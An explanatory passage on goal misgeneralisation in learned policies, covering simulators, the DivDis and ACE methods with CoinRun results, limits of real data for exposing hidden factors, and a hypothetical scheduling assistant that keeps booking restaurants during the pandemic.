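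This approach requires a list of meaningful variables. A policy that receives camera images also receives the wall's colour, unless another system first extracts the relevant variables. That system may itself rely on shortcuts. The simulator also has to model how each variable affects the task. If it omits the effect of humidity on friction, humidity will appear not to matter in a simulated experiment.

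Another approach is to train several models that fit the same data but disagree on other inputs. Retraining with new random seeds may not produce this disagreement, as the CoinRun agents showed. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) reviews methods that make models disagree. One of these, DivDis, gives a single network several outputs and penalizes the information they share on a second, unlabelled dataset.

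Armstrong and colleagues apply a similar idea to CoinRun with a proprietary algorithm called ACE. Their agent first trained on ordinary levels. It then explored 50 levels with moved coins, without rewards, and recorded the first 50 steps of each. ACE used these recordings to produce two hypotheses, one that the reward was for reaching the right-hand end and one that it was for reaching the coin. A person looked at a typical image for each hypothesis and chose the coin. The agent then continued training on the new levels, using the chosen hypothesis in place of the real reward.

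| Agent | Coins collected in 50,000 new levels |
|---|---|
| Random movements to the right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| ACE, pursuing both hypotheses | 65.4% |
| ACE, after a person chose | 71.7% |

Running right collects more than half of the coins by accident, so the 59.1% for ordinary training is much less impressive than it looks. Armstrong and colleagues compare the agents with random movement. ACE increased the margin over random movement from 3.6 to 16.2 percentage points, but still missed more than a quarter of the coins.

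This method needs unlabelled data in which the two features don't always occur together. If the coin had also been at the end of each of the 50 new levels, both hypotheses would have fitted every recording. Models can differ in many ways, so the algorithm may also find a difference that doesn't matter, and a person has to recognize which hypothesis is right.

Real data can expose factors that are missing from both the simulator and the engineer's list. But when a policy fails on a real robot, the engineer can't tell the cause from the failure alone and may still have to change one factor at a time to find it.

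Using real data to adjust a model may also hide a missing factor. For example, the method in *A Practical Causal Framework for Autonomous Mobile Robots* uses a brief period of real observation to update the probabilities in its causal graph. The graph relates battery use to the robot's speed and other factors but omits battery temperature. If the battery drains faster in the cold, an update made in cold weather will raise the expected battery use without revealing why, and the estimate will be wrong again when the weather changes. The paper acknowledges that an unmodelled factor of this kind would require relearning the graph's structure.

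Finally, real data can't reveal that a model depends on something that stayed constant while engineers collected the data. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical assistant that schedules a user's social life. It learns that meetings take place in restaurants, because all of its training data are real data from before the COVID-19 pandemic. During the pandemic, it keeps booking tables although the user would prefer a video call.
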